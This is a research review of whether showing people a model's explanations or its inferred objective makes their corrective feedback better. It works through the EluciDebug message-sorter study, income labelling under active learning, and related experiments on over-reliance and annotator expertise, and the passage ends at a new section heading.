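# Do explanations of a model's objectives improve human corrective feedback?

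## What counts as an explanation, and how the quality of a correction is measured

Corrective feedback is any input a person gives a machine-learning system to change its behaviour. It can be a label, a choice between two outputs, a new demonstration of a task, or an edit to the reasons the system gives. People giving feedback usually see what the system did but have to guess what it has learned. Researchers in several fields have asked whether the feedback improves when the system first shows people the objective it has inferred, or how it arrived at an output.

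Recommendation feeds are an everyday example. Someone who is tired of marathon videos can hide one, but cannot tell how the system will respond. It might drop running, sport in general, or only that creator. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a screen that lists the topics the system has linked to a user and lets the user ask for more or less of each. By June 2026 the screen covered the whole app. It makes sense only if people who can see the inferred topics correct the system better than people who just react to videos, and sometimes they don't.

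### How a model learns from feedback

Labels are the simplest kind of feedback. A spam filter predicts "spam" or "not spam" by weighing features, which are measurable aspects of an input, such as the words in a message. When a person supplies the right label, training adjusts the weights to move the prediction towards it. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes systems that make these updates immediately and in small steps, so that a person sees the effect of one correction before making the next.

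For many tasks, such as moving a robot arm or answering a vague request, nobody can write down the correct behaviour, so the system has to learn a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, from people. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. People react to behaviour they have watched, most often by choosing the better of two examples. Their choices train a reward model, which estimates the scoring rule they have in mind. The system then adjusts its behaviour to score well on that estimate.

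When a person gives demonstrations, the learner infers the objective from what the person did. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a standard mathematical model of this inference. Each path the robot could take has a total for every feature, such as how far the cup tilts and how close it comes to a laptop. The path's reward R is a weighted sum of those totals. The learner assumes that a person picks a path with probability proportional to exp(β × R), so higher-reward paths are more likely, lower-reward paths are still possible, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. It then looks for the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable. Those weights are the inferred objective, which is the system's estimate of what it should pursue.

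The inference can be wrong even when the person makes no mistake. In an example from Merker and colleagues, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot infer from this whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to show that it matters. Distance to the laptop is then an underspecified feature, meaning one that matters to the person but that their feedback so far has taught poorly.

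*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses "corrective" more narrowly, only for an improved version of a particular piece of behaviour. It treats demonstrations as separate because they don't refer to an earlier attempt. The wider sense suits this report's question better, because a second demonstration given after the robot has skimmed the laptop is meant to correct the robot.

### Four things a system can show

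Researchers use the word "explanation" for at least four different displays. One is the inferred objective itself, as in Instagram's list of topics. Another is the system's uncertainty about that objective. Merker and colleagues' robot shows messages such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and then asks for another demonstration. A later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), adds this kind of explanation to a choice between two behaviours, so that the person knows which feature to look at when choosing.

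A system can also show its reasons for a single output. A classifier that calls a beer review positive might highlight the words that led to that label. Finally, a system can show evidence or criticism that bears on an output, such as a quotation from a web page or a list of suspected mistakes. Unlike reasons, evidence is something a person can check without trusting the model. One tool may offer both. The fact-checking assistant in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives human raters search results, selected quotations, a chain of reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers could switch these parts on and off separately.

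Knowing why an agent took an action seems to be different from knowing its goal. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the video game Ms. Pacman. The researchers trained four agents, each on a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or dying as fast as possible. They then gave 100 people an explanation of an agent's decision at one moment in the game and asked which goal it was pursuing. Guessing would score 25%. People scored 28.7% with a sentence describing the agent's next action, and 22.5% with a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. They scored 34.9% with a forecast of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, and 53.0% with a video of what the agent had done from a similar position. With the heat map, the most popular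 answer was wrong for all four goals. People were often highly confident despite these scores. The study used only one game and lay participants.

Most studies test explanations that give reasons for a single output, or evidence about it. Explanations of the objective are rarer, and early work on them mostly didn't test whether they improve corrections. The studies discussed in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) tested whether people understood an agent's reward function, for instance by having them predict its actions. Understanding an objective is presumably a step towards correcting it, but people who do well on such a test may not give better corrections.

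### Two predictions

The optimistic prediction is that an explanation helps people find a model's fault and correct it directly. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer, Alice, whose email program sorts her messages into folders. It misfiles a message about hockey from her colleague Bob, and she moves it to "sports". She hopes the program will learn to sort by the topic, but it may learn to sort by the sender instead. If the program showed her the words it relies on, she could add or remove the relevant ones herself rather than wait weeks for enough messages to correct it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) makes the more general claim that people who know about a model's bugs can point to effective improvements. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable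 Active Learning (XAL)*, add that a visibly bad reason should make a bad output easier to reject, especially for someone who lacks full knowledge of the subject.

Two older studies by Rosenthal and Dey, which Amershi and colleagues recount, give this some support. People in the studies labelled emails, activities and sensor recordings. Their labels were most accurate when they saw enough context and the system's current prediction, but not how uncertain the system was about that prediction.

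The opposite prediction starts from anchoring, in which a displayed answer or reason pulls a person's judgment towards it. Ghai and colleagues explain why this could be a particular problem in training. To save labour, many systems ask people only about the items on which the model is least certain, and its answers to those items make the worst anchors. Explanations also take time and effort to read, and they can make an error more credible. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without examining their accuracy or logic.

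Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this worry in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Earlier successes had come from tasks where the AI was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people helped by the AI 74.6%, so the AI would have done better without them. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as a person, and had 1,626 people judge beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. People and AI together were more accurate than either alone. Explanations added no significant gain over displaying the AI's confidence, because they tended to raise accuracy where the AI was right and lower it where the AI was wrong.

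That is good evidence about whether people accept or reject an answer, but weaker evidence about Alice, because nobody in the experiment was training anything. The hopeful prediction is largely about the content of a correction, and the gloomy one is about whether a person notices errors at all. Both could hold for the same person, who might overlook more errors but correct the rest more precisely. Results differ between settings. People taught a robot better after it named the goal it was unsure about, whereas fact-checking raters who saw an AI's reasoning along with its verdict did worse on the items the AI had got wrong.

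### Measuring a correction

The most common measure is the accuracy of the person's judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 16 of them reported accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they changed their minds after seeing its answer. None of these measures alone shows whether people can tell good advice from bad or simply follow whatever the AI advises.

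If the aim is to train a model, the natural measure is how much the model improves on unseen data after it is retrained on the feedback. For a robot, researchers can compare the weights it learned with the ones the person was trying to teach. Accurate judgments do not guarantee improvement, because a correct label changes a filter very little if the filter already sorts that message correctly. A related measure is improvement per action, where an action is one label, one edit or one demonstration. Time also matters because explanations require attention. If a correction made with an explanation teaches the model twice as much but takes three times as long, the person would teach the model more in an hour without explanations.

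Two further measures split the items by whether the AI was right. Over-reliance means doing worse with AI help than without it on items where the AI is wrong. Under-reliance means failing to use the help on items where the AI is right. Many studies define over-reliance more loosely, as ending up with the AI's wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis show that this looser definition includes people who were wrong before seeing the advice, got wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the AI may have changed nothing. Jain and colleagues compare assisted raters with unassisted ones on the same items, which isolates the harm caused by the assistance.

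The comparison with unaided people is one reason a study needs three arms. In the first, people see no AI output; in the second, they see the output alone; and in the third, they see the output with an explanation. Ghai and colleagues used this design for a task in which people judged strangers' incomes from short profiles. Researchers need the first arm to compute over-reliance in the strict sense, and the second to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the output itself.

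The second arm matters a lot in practice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that on similar tasks the AI's prediction alone tends to raise accuracy substantially. In its own experiment, 30% of the people who saw only the prediction outperformed the AI. The rate was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the same people's accuracy after they saw the prediction and again after they saw the explanation. Accuracy was 33.67% both times when the AI was wrong, and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right.

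*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who do not. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments suggests that this difference will be large when the explanation gives people information they lack. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text, but did little to help them judge the sentiment of reviews, where the explanations offered hardly any such information.

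### Why overall accuracy can mislead

A study can report success while oversight gets worse. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 items, and unaided people are 70% accurate both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. With explanations, their accuracy rises to 90% where the AI is right but falls to 40% where it is wrong, so their overall accuracy rises to 75%.

| Correct human judgments | AI right (70 items) | AI wrong (30 items) | All 100 items |
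|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| With explanations | 63 | 12 | 75 |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. The people and the AI together are now more accurate than either alone, which is the standard Bansal and colleagues set for a worthwhile team. But people catch 12 of the AI's errors, down from 21.

The more accurate the AI is, the more explanations raise overall accuracy. If the AI is right on a share p of the items and people behave as before, explanations change overall accuracy by 0.20p − 0.30(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.6. With an AI that is right on 90 of 100 items, explanations raise overall accuracy from 70% to 85%, but people catch four of the ten errors instead of seven.

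For training, the column of AI errors matters most. If each item has only two possible answers, a person who misses an error has approved it. In the example, approved errors double from 9 to 18 even though total wrong judgments drop from 30 to 25. The model then receives feedback confirming those 18 mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that it is naive to call this meaningful oversight when explanations work by inducing blind trust.

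A similar pattern appears in real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with an AI that was right three times in four. Explanations made their decisions more accurate by leading them to follow the AI's advice more often, whether or not it was correct.

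## A message sorter that shows its word weights and lets users change them

In 2015 Kulesza and colleagues built and tested EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email client. It predicts which folder each message belongs in, shows the words behind its predictions, and lets the user change how much each word counts. After half an hour, people using it had a better sorter than people who could only label messages, and they had given fewer corrections. But the people who saw explanations also got a new way to give feedback, so the experiment doesn't quite show that explanations improve corrections, though it became a standard reference for that claim.

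### How the sorter decides, and how a user changes it

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. With two folders, hockey and baseball, the program starts with each folder's share of the messages already filed, which favors the bigger folder. It multiplies that share by the probability of each word in the message, given the folder. It then predicts that the message belongs in the folder with the larger product.

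The probability of a word in a folder is

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and the sums run over all the words the program uses. The smoothing term p, normally 1, keeps the product from becoming zero when a word has never appeared in the folder.

A program might use ten words that together appear 30 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, appears seven times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. Its probability is (1 + 7) / (10 + 30) = 0.2 for hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 30) = 0.025 for baseball. If the folders are the same size, a message that contains "Stanley" and none of the other nine words has an 89% chance of being about hockey. If the baseball folder holds three times as many messages and the word counts stay the same, the chance falls to 73%.

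Users correct the program by changing the smoothing term, p. Each word has a bar for each folder, and a taller bar means a higher probability. When the user drags a bar up, the program raises p for that word in that folder. Suppose "ice" has appeared once each in the hockey and baseball folders and has a probability of 0.05 in both, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The user drags the hockey bar until p rises from 1 to 11, which has the same effect as ten more appearances of "ice" in the hockey folder. The hockey probability becomes (11 + 1) / (20 + 30) = 0.24, and "ice" is now almost five times as likely in a hockey message as in a baseball one.

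If p were fixed, its effect would shrink as the user labelled more messages and F grew. The program therefore rescales p in proportion to F, so early corrections keep their strength.

### The design principles

Kulesza and colleagues wanted explanations to be sound, meaning true of the actual model rather than a simplified version of it. For each prediction, EluciDebug shows a word cloud in which a word's size depends on the ratio between its two probabilities. A bar chart below it shows folder sizes, the only other thing that affects the prediction. The researchers also wanted explanations to be complete, so another panel lists every word the program uses.

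Completeness conflicts with another principle, not overwhelming the user, so the researchers shrank the model. EluciDebug starts with only the ten words that best separate the folders in its training messages. The researchers had already checked that raising the number to 50 did not improve its predictions.

Explanations should also be actionable, because people tend to ignore information they can't use. In EluciDebug, users edit the list of words directly by adding words, removing them and dragging bars to change their weights. They can undo any number of changes, because corrections can make predictions worse. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) reports that some people's corrections had done this in the team's previous work. The paper describes an earlier prototype that let people ask why a message was going to a certain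 folder and then edit the answer.

The program was meant to act on all feedback and show the effect of every correction, even small ones. Arrows mark rises and falls in confidence, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

### What happened in 30 minutes

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37, the control group, used a version without the explanations or the word controls, so they could only label messages. Both versions started with ten labelled messages, five about hockey and five about baseball, and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

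The researchers scored each person's sorter by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of messages placed in the hockey folder that are about hockey. Recall is the share of all hockey messages that are placed there. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1, and a poor result on either measure lowers it. If half the messages are about hockey, a sorter that puts everything in the hockey folder has perfect recall, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

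| Average per person | Control group | EluciDebug group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 0 | 61 |
| F1 gain per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, using the program's word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the sorter (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

On the sorters that people worked with, the EluciDebug group did better with fewer actions, and each action improved F1 about twice as much. On average, they removed 7.4 of the ten words originally in the program's word list and added 34.5 of their own.

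The EluciDebug group's understanding score was 52% higher than the control group's. The researchers showed people three short training messages about swimming and tennis, then asked how the program would sort 12 new messages and why. Almost all of the reliable difference came from "subtle" words, which affect the predictions but have no obvious link to the topic. The EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these and the control group 2.8. But the EluciDebug group had a word list for the new topics during the test, so some of the gap must reflect what they could read there rather than what they had learned in the previous half hour. The folder-size chart doesn't seem to have helped most people, since a majority in both groups got none of the questions about folder size right.

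People who understood their sorter better tended to train a better one, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It was calculated across both groups combined, so it could arise simply because the EluciDebug group did better on both measures.

### The reversal

The fifth row of the table shows the opposite result. After the experiment, the researchers retrained each participant's sorter using all the words in the messages they had labelled. The control group's average F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.94, while the EluciDebug group's reached only 0.87.

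The main reason is that the control group had supplied almost four times as many labels, and a model with a large vocabulary can make use of them. The reanalysis also used only labels, so it discarded the EluciDebug group's 61 word edits. When Kulesza and colleagues compared sorters after equal numbers of actions, up to 100, the control group's sorters never did better.

Comparing the groups at equal numbers of actions favours EluciDebug, though. Both groups had 30 minutes, and the people who only labelled messages provided the data for the better sorter. The word controls seem to have drawn people away from labelling. Three people in the EluciDebug group labelled nothing, while the least active person in the control group labelled 56 messages, more than the EluciDebug group's average.

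The researchers imposed the ten-word limit to keep the explanation readable, but it also applied to the control group, who had no explanation to read. Removing it added 0.17 to the control group's F1 without any change in their feedback, about twice the 0.08 advantage that the EluciDebug group had under the limit. Making a model simple enough to explain can therefore lower its F1 by more than the explanation raises it, at least when labels are quick to produce. If labels are scarce, as they are for Alice, the result favours EluciDebug.

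### Separating the explanation from the word controls

The control group had neither information about how the sorter worked nor a way to edit its words, and either difference could explain the EluciDebug group's lead. People may have made better corrections because they understood the model. Alternatively, telling the sorter that "goalie" means hockey may teach it more efficiently than labelling another message, and people might have been able to do that without seeing any explanation.

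Explanations and feedback controls usually come together. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of this kind of work, notes that the form of the feedback tends to follow the form of the explanation. In most of the text-classification studies it covers, people saw the words that were important to a model and said which were relevant. This pairing is sensible design, but it makes it hard to tell whether the explanation or the form of feedback caused any improvement.

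Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, tested word feedback without the explanation, so participants never saw which words a model relied on. They gave 43 people with no background in machine learning 24 messages, each already labelled with one of four topics, and 12 minutes to highlight any text that would help a computer recognise each topic. The participants' highlights still improved every learning method they tried, compared with training on the labels alone. About 40% of the highlights were phrases, punctuation or other features that the models had not been using.

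People missed some useful words. Das and colleagues compared participants' choices with those of an "oracle", a procedure that calculates which words are most informative, and the oracle's words improved the models more. Its top word for the medicine topic was "writes", which no participant highlighted. A display of the model's words would have shown them "writes", but they might not have kept it, given how many of the starting words the EluciDebug group removed.

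*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test. The researchers used the same hockey and baseball task and varied explanations and feedback independently. Half of the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, some people gave no feedback, some corrected or confirmed labels, and some named three words that should matter. The researchers ran the experiment once with a weak model and once with a strong one, with 180 people each time, and applied everyone's feedback to the model afterwards.

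Word feedback raised the weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to 86.2%, and labels raised it to 83.6%. For both kinds of feedback, seeing explanations changed the improvement by less than 0.2 percentage points. The strong model started at 94.4% and had little room to improve, and explanations again made no real difference.

This is fairly good evidence that the word controls, rather than the explanations, produced most of EluciDebug's advantage. About 30 people gave word feedback in each condition, and the accuracy of the resulting models had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With groups that small, the study could have missed a benefit of about a point, but it is very unlikely to have missed one comparable to the 9.7 points gained from word feedback.

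The result for labels is less informative. Everyone labelled the same 20 messages, and when the researchers asked for the correct topics, only 1% of the answers were wrong, so an explanation could hardly have improved them. It might have helped people choose which messages to label, but they weren't given that choice. One member of EluciDebug's control group wanted this kind of help, saying that more information would help users "target emails to categorize". The EluciDebug data offer slight evidence that it works. In the reanalysis that used only labels, the EluciDebug group's sorters were as good as or better than the control group's after the same number of actions, and Kulesza and colleagues concluded that the EluciDebug group's labels were usually more useful. But that group also had other tools, so they may simply have saved labelling for the messages where it mattered.

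Smith-Renner and colleagues also tested a more limited version of the idea, in which participants saw three words at a time, couldn't browse the model's full vocabulary, and never saw the effect of their corrections. The explanations changed which words people suggested. With the weak model, 28% of suggested words matched the model's own top words when those were highlighted, compared with 21% when they weren't. With the strong model, the figures were 52% and 40%. People may have anchored on the highlighted words, or they may have recognised them as good ones. Either way, the explanations didn't make their feedback more useful.

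### Which explanation, and how much of it

An earlier experiment gives some evidence that the content of an explanation matters. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) had 74 people correct a program that assigned codes to segments of interview transcripts, a routine task in social science. All four versions showed the program's most influential words and let people suggest others. One version added explanations of the program's logic, such as which missing words it had counted as evidence. Another added a pie chart of the program's confidence in each prediction and a bar showing whether it was using one code too often. A third had all of these additions, and the basic version had none.

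Only the version with the confidence chart and the code-balance bar improved significantly on the same people's label changes alone. The average gain in F1 was 18%, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. In the other versions, many of the corrections did more harm than good. Letting people see and edit a model's words therefore doesn't guarantee better corrections. The version with every explanation didn't produce a significant improvement, though a simpler one did, and Kulesza and colleagues suspected that the number of displays had confused people. The confidence chart also had a drawback, in that one person used it to settle cases they were undecided about and another "felt like I HAD to agree with the program".

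EluciDebug's principle of showing the effect of every correction also has a risk: people may fit the model to the examples they see. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) examined this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* with 25 people who knew some machine learning. Each person reviewed 56 words in a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. For every word, they saw how the model would score with and without it, then decided whether to keep it. They fitted the model to the reviews used for these scores, on which the average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On a separate set of 2,500 reviews, it went from 0.774 to 0.763, which is not a significant change.

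Wu and colleagues then simulated the process across three datasets and several learning methods, and found no net benefit on average. Word selection was more likely to help with 500 examples than with 5,000, which is consistent with EluciDebug, where there were ten examples. The corrections also differed, since Wu's participants could only keep or delete words the model already had, while most of the EluciDebug group's edits added new knowledge.

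Users don't reliably notice when their corrections aren't working. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a text classifier's topic predictions, and some also adjusted its list of relevant words. Participants in every condition thought the classifier was getting more accurate, although its accuracy never changed.

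Explanations had little chance to improve the labels themselves in any of these experiments, because almost anyone can tell hockey from baseball. People could easily make mistakes on the income task that Ghai and colleagues used.

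## Annotators who saw a model's reasons while labelling incomes

It is hard to tell from a short census profile whether someone earns more than $80,000, so an explanation could make people's labels better or worse. Ghai and colleagues had people label profiles for a model that retrained after every answer. Showing them the model's reasons made no measurable difference to how well it learned. The explanations seem to have helped people who knew the task label more accurately, but led those who didn't to accept more of the model's mistakes.

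### How the model picks its questions

The study used active learning, in which the model selects the items that people label. The most common method, uncertainty sampling, picks the item the model is least certain about.

The model was a logistic regression, which gives each profile a score:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the person, such as age or occupation, and each w is the weight the model has learned for it. The term b, which sets the base chance, is negative because most people earn less than $80,000. The model converts the score, s, into a probability of earning more, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). A score of zero gives 50%, so uncertainty sampling picks the profile whose score is closest to zero.

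This makes the person's task harder as the model improves. A model trained on two profiles makes uncertain predictions for almost everyone, including people whose income is easy to guess. After 200 labels, the easy cases have scores far from zero, and the model selects profiles with some features that suggest a high income and others that suggest a low one. People tend to find those hard too. Participants who saw no model output correctly labelled 66.7% of the profiles selected by the early model and 54.2% of those selected by the late model (chance was 50%).

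### The experiment

The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and analysed the results of 36 of them, 12 in each of three arms: profile only, prediction, and prediction with explanation. People who saw a prediction said whether it was right instead of supplying a label. The explanation was a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction. Each bar's length was the feature's value multiplied by its weight, and its colour showed whether the feature pushed the prediction above or below $80,000. Another bar showed the base chance.

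Everyone started with 20 practice profiles and saw the true answer after each one. They could also consult a document listing the share of people earning over $80,000 in each occupation, age group and so on. The researchers used the practice scores to measure task knowledge.

Each person then taught two models, in random order, by labelling 20 profiles for each. The early model had learned from two profiles and was 50% to 55% accurate. The late model had learned from 200 more correct labels, and its accuracy had almost stopped rising.

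| Model | What people saw | Model accuracy after 20 labels | Gain in points | Agreement with the model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Profile only | 67.0% | 13.7 | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Early | Prediction | 64.2% | 11.7 | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Early | Prediction and explanation | 64.0% | 11.8 | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Late | Profile only | 80.4% | 0.1 | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| Late | Prediction | 80.8% | 0.2 | 55.8% | 58.8% |
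| Late | Prediction and explanation | 80.3% | −0.2 | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Model accuracy did not differ significantly between the arms. We can infer very little from this for the late model, because 20 more labels hardly change a model already trained on 200. The early model had plenty of room to improve, and its accuracy rose slightly more with labels from people who saw no model output.

People who saw explanations agreed with the model more than people who saw only the profile, by 7.9 points for the early model and 12.1 for the late one. Showing the prediction alone accounts for 3.3 and 7.9 of those points, so much of the increase came from showing any answer.

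### Why task knowledge mattered

The main finding does not show in the averages. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, the effect of seeing an explanation on labelling accuracy rose with a person's practice score (β = 0.67, standard error 0.29, p = 0.03). For every two extra practice profiles a person had judged correctly, the effect rose by about 6.7 percentage points, though the standard error is large and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 12. For people with low practice scores, explanations reduced accuracy.

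The researchers also measured how often the model was wrong when people agreed with it. The coefficient was −0.89 (standard error 0.45, p = 0.05), meaning that explanations raised the share of errors among the predictions that less knowledgeable people approved. Overall agreement with the model followed the same pattern more weakly (p = 0.10). Explanations had no such effect on how often people wrongly rejected a prediction.

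Ghai and colleagues had expected people with less knowledge to benefit most from seeing the model's reasons. But people can only recognise a bad reason if they have some idea what a good one would be. Someone who doesn't know how strongly marriage predicts income can't judge whether the bar beside "marital status" is too long.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) warns that a model may overfit to wrong labels and spread the mistakes. Ghai and colleagues found no significant damage of this kind. But their experiment could easily have missed it, because each person gave only 20 labels per model and the explanations improved some people's labels while worsening others'.

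### Trust, ratings and comments

Explanations did help people judge the model as a whole. On a five-point scale, people who saw them rated their trust in deploying the early model at 2.42 and the late one at 2.99. Among people who saw only the profile, trust barely changed, from 3.14 to 3.00, although the late model was far more accurate. Better-calibrated trust could help someone decide when to stop labelling. But it doesn't seem to have protected people from individual errors, since those who saw explanations agreed with the early model most, even though they trusted it least.

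People in this arm also rated each explanation, and they gave higher ratings when the prediction was correct (p < 0.01). A model could in principle learn from these ratings as well as from labels. When people had rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was correct, though this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). When they had accepted a prediction, their ratings didn't differ between correct and incorrect ones. A developer might therefore use the ratings to recover correct predictions that people had rejected, but probably not to find incorrect ones they had accepted.

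People in the explanation arm also wrote 258 comments. About 45% were unusable, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. In 81 of the other 142, people asked for a change in how much a feature counted, and in 28 they asked to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. People who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the person's job. People who saw the bar chart also objected to the weight on marriage, age or gender; one was "not sure why females would be rated negatively". They typically mentioned one feature at a time and said which way to change it, without giving a number.

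This supports the idea that explanations help people say more precisely what is wrong with a model. But the model in this study learned only from labels, so nobody knows whether the comments would have improved it. Unlike the message sorter's users, these participants could not change the model's weights themselves.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tried to use feedback about features in *Active Learning++*. An annotator labels each profile and ranks its features by importance. Ten models, each trained on a different sample of the labelled profiles, make predictions, and the system selects a profile on which they disagree as the next question. Models whose feature rankings resemble the annotator's get more weight when the system measures disagreement. The learner reached an F1 of 0.54 after about 12 questions on average, compared with 26 when all ten models had equal weight.

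The annotator in that test was another logistic regression, trained on half the full dataset. It could rank every feature consistently, and displayed explanations could not influence it. The people in the earlier study usually commented on just one feature, so the gain from real annotators may be much smaller.

### How much 12 people per arm can show

Each human agreement or accuracy figure in the table is based on 240 labels. Even if everyone were equally skilled, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points between two arms. Only the 12.1-point rise in agreement with the late model is clearly larger than that. The 4-to-5-point differences in agreement between seeing a prediction and seeing an explanation could easily be due to chance.

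The result about task knowledge is fragile for other reasons too. When people are divided into high and low scorers, each arm has only about six of each. The researchers also tested three personal characteristics (task knowledge, experience with AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking) against about ten outcomes, and dropped the interactions that weren't significant. With that many tests, chance alone might produce a few p-values between 0.03 and 0.05. But 20 practice profiles measure a person's knowledge only roughly, which usually makes a real relationship look weaker. The finding is plausible, but the study was too small to test it well.

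Most studies cannot show which people explanations help, because they look at average effects. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran a similar three-arm comparison. Predictions tended to improve people's accuracy, but they found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved it further. An average would look like this if explanations helped some people and misled others. Raees and Papangelis found that studies often fail to relate people's expertise to how they rely on AI.

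### Later tests of the expertise effect

Later experiments provide stronger evidence that explanations harm people with little knowledge than that they help people with more. In the largest, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points among people who saw its prediction and confidence, and by 21.1 points among those who also read an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 points in the first group and 13.4 points in the second.

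Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who seemed to resist the AI's errors. But they had a much harder task, naming the condition in a photograph, and their unaided first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. Explanations didn't make the physicians more accurate than predictions alone. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 without, a difference that was not significant.

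Professional experience may be a poor measure of task knowledge. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people whether examples of praise for a student were effective. When the AI was wrong, tutors erred 66.0% of the time if they saw only its answer and 75.0% if they also saw its reasoning. The other participants' error rates were 75.5% and 79.7%. The reasoning misled tutors at least as much as it misled the others. But the tutors were no more accurate than the others without AI (69.6% against 71.4%), so they lacked the advantage in task knowledge that seemed to protect people in the income study.

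In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) divided 136 people into experts and non-experts using a bird identification test, which is more informative than a job title. When the AI gave wrong advice, experts were more likely than non-experts to keep a correct answer. When the advice was right, the quality of the explanation mattered more to non-experts, who followed the advice more often if the explanation was also correct. This fits the idea that people with less knowledge rely more on the reasons they see. However, everyone saw explanations, so the experts might have resisted the wrong advice equally well without them.

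One study seems to suggest the opposite. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians diagnostic advice, sometimes with marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.66% among physicians who weren't radiologists (p = 0.042) and by a non-significant 3.41% among radiologists. But all the advice was correct, so physicians who simply followed it did well. The study can't show how the marks would have affected accuracy if the advice had been wrong.

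Expertise offers only limited protection from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The radiologists saw no explanations, but practised fact-checkers also did worse when an AI assistant's reasoning led them towards a wrong verdict.

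Ghai and colleagues suggested having people make their own judgment before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders and found that when the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. Judging first takes more time per item, which would offset some of the labour active learning is meant to save.

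## Image classifiers whose stated reasons people correct

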